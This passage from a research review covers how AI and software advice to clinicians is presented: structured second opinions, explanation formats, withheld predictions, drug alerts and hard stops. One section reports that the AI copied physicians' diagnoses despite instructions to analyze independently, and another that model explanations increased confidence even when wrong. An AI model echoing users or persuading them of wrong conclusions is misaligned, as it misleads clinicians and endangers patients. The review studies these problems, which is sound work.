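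The trial did not report the two switching rates, but it compared answers before and after the AI's second opinion. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Since 61 of the first answers already had full marks, physicians improved 52 of the remaining 85, or 61%. The harmful switching rate is harder to estimate because the published results don't show how often the AI's advice was bad. Twelve lower scores would be few if the AI had been wrong in 60 cases but many if it had been wrong in 15. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from thinking again.

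Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to how their system structures the work. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who had access to ordinary GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it, although the model alone scored about as well as in the new trial. The comparison gives some support to their explanation, but the physicians in the new trial may just have been better at using generative AI, since 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

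The AI often repeated the diagnoses of a physician who answered first, although it was instructed to analyze each case independently. In a check of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them. When it had not, its list contained all three of a comparable physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

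Because of this copying, the synthesis may credit a diagnosis to both the physician and the AI when the AI has only repeated the physician's. A developer could largely prevent this by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, and giving it both opinions only for the comparison. The system would still record what the physician thought before she saw the advice, which is the main benefit of asking her first.

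Cases took longer on average when the physician gave an opinion before the AI did (688 seconds) than after (631 seconds), though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Clinicians could spend an extra minute and a half on a puzzling diagnosis, but not on every prescription.

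Open disagreement did not seem to make the system unpopular. At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they enjoyed working with it and would use it in their daily job. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and the researchers did not test a version that concealed disagreements. Nearly all also said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, which is not necessarily good when the AI may have been copying those diagnoses. The trial used only written cases based on real patients, so it could not show whether patients would benefit.

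### Explaining the advice

An explanation's format seems to affect whether it exposes bad advice or makes it more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a radiology experiment that compared ways for a language model to present its advice, including a short answer, a list of possible diagnoses and a step-by-step account of its reasoning.

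Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. It also helped physicians accept the model's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice, which is close to what the two switching rates measure. The list made physicians more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors are used to such lists. A statement from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, suggests that the steps make the AI's assumptions visible, while short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

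This explanation is plausible. If a model's output includes the finding that a lung nodule has grown since last year, the radiologist can check last year's scan. If the output is only "probably cancer," she has to accept or reject the conclusion as a whole. A list gives the doctor more possibilities without any more reasons to believe them. It may also reassure her by including her first idea, as seemed to happen with the family doctors in Kourtidis and colleagues' experiments.

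Researchers should not judge an explanation by how many clinicians it convinces. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors read a language model's explanations of how patients' complaints supported particular diagnoses. The explanations made the doctors significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses, but between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors, which measuring agreement alone would not have revealed.

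People without medical training may be especially easy to persuade. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which non-experts judged whether photographs of moles showed cancer. Every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were the most persuasive and increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

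Checking an explanation also takes effort that clinicians do not always make. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, for example, rereading the case would have exposed the flawed advice about the woman with drooping eyelids, but physicians had to think of doing so. Step-by-step reasoning gives clinicians more to check, but it takes longer to read, and a busy clinician may skip to the conclusion.

Explanations probably do not make advice less popular with clinicians. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians in one experiment rated advice higher in quality, and diagnosed the images more accurately, when it marked the part of the X-ray behind the prediction. But in RSNA's chest X-ray experiment, physicians did slightly worse when wrong advice came with a box on the image than when it came with past images, which suggests that marking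 an image does not always protect against wrong advice. None of these experiments tested explanations in routine patient care.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A system could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. In theory, this prevents automation bias while keeping the system's good advice. Developers have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that a clinician who receives no prediction will decide as she would have without AI.

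Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read written cases similar to those in the researchers' earlier study of biased AI and decided whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to hide. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was in the hidden set, nearly all of which were wrong:

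| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy partly recovered, and the remaining gap from the 62% without AI was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

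The clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this, but they may have forgotten it while treating a patient. Alternatively, the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to those conditions and away from the one whose prediction was hidden. Something similar may have happened in Taib and colleagues' breast screening experiment, where readers missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked.

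Among clinicians who had used decision support at work, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher with withheld predictions than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not used it. Experience may teach clinicians how to interpret a withheld prediction. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the researchers did not design the study to compare such groups.

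The order of the cases also makes the result less certain. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or boredom could have caused some of the later errors, but neither would explain why unneeded treatment returned to its original level.

A system in clinical use would probably do worse. The researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. Without those diagnoses, a system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones.

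Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions (an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they saw every prediction (1.20) or worked without AI (1.17). Jabbour and colleagues did not report satisfaction or how long each decision took. They suggest that more training might help clinicians remember to consider the conditions for which the AI withheld a prediction.

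### Redesigning drug alerts

Drug alerts are the only kind of advice for which researchers have compared many designs in ordinary practice. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of how prescribers responded to these alerts. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, so clicking "acknowledge" or promising to monitor the patient was not enough.

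Most of the systems interrupted prescribers with pop-up windows. Among the 22 systems for which researchers checked patients' records for later changes, prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice delivered in other ways (p = 0.026). Only seven systems delivered advice without pop-ups. Four sent alerts to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber, two used mail or fax, and one left it to prescribers to start the check themselves.

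Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that appeared to increase acceptance. Grading alerts by risk, offering one-click corrections and requiring a reason for each override did not clearly help. Hussain and colleagues suggest that messages from pharmacists may have been more polite than those from the software. Some pop-ups used large red capital letters and took several clicks and keystrokes to dismiss, which may have seemed patronizing. Prescribers are also used to consulting pharmacists about drugs, and a pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before they reach anyone else.

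Having a pharmacist discard irrelevant alerts could raise the acceptance rate without changing anyone's judgment, as may have happened in Baltimore. It would still spare prescribers many interruptions, but it takes up the pharmacist's time and is safe only if the pharmacist recognizes the alerts that matter.

Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. In three studies that each used two methods, counting clicks in the alert window gave acceptance rates of 26%, 40% and 18%, while searching the record for later changes gave 41%, 66% and 47%. Clicks can miss changes made later, since a prescriber may dismiss a warning about a high dose and then lower the dose an hour afterward. In a study in Seoul, checking the records lowered the acceptance rate, because many physicians dropped an order and then placed it again. Neither method can show whether a prescriber would have corrected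 the order without the alert.

The review did not compare satisfaction, and few of its studies reported both acceptance and patient outcomes. Resentment may still be part of the problem. Participants in a 2013 European workshop, described in *On the alert*, agreed that alerts often cause negative feelings, for instance by criticizing the user's clinical decisions. They proposed testing whether clinicians would be more receptive if they could adjust the colors, fonts and layout. The Australian junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues also wanted more personalized alerts, better design and more relevant content. Better design might make useful alerts easier to accept, but it would not make up for unhelpful content.

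### Forcing the clinician to stop

The most forceful way to present disagreement is a hard stop, which blocks an order completely or lets it through only if someone else approves it. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe the trial, mentioned earlier, that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals. It tested a nearly hard-stop alert against prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

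The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the alert or to the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn the prescriber. The alert stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need." A clinician could bypass it by calling the pharmacy or recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

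The alert had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of the alerts (111 of 194). In the comparison group, the figure was 13.5% (20 of 148 orders that would have set off the alert). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have become used to the alert or learned to get around it.

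These acceptance rates include patients who needed the drug that the alert had blocked. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients, so the researchers linked the alert to a delay or omission in about one in 13. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

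The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the researchers could ethically withhold it from half of the clinicians, but it ended the trial early because of the four patients. Their cases don't prove that the alert did more harm than good because, as Strom and Schinnar point out, nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many suffered from the interaction. The trial also did not measure clinicians' satisfaction or the time they spent on the phone to the pharmacy.

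Forced stops are easiest to justify when almost no patient is an exception. For example, restoring the block on the drug combinations in Edrees and colleagues' study would probably have delayed few needed treatments, since reviewers approved of almost none of the overrides. The Philadelphia alert was riskier because a patient could urgently need either drug. The prescriber then had to decide which one to stop and what to give instead, with little help from the pop-up.
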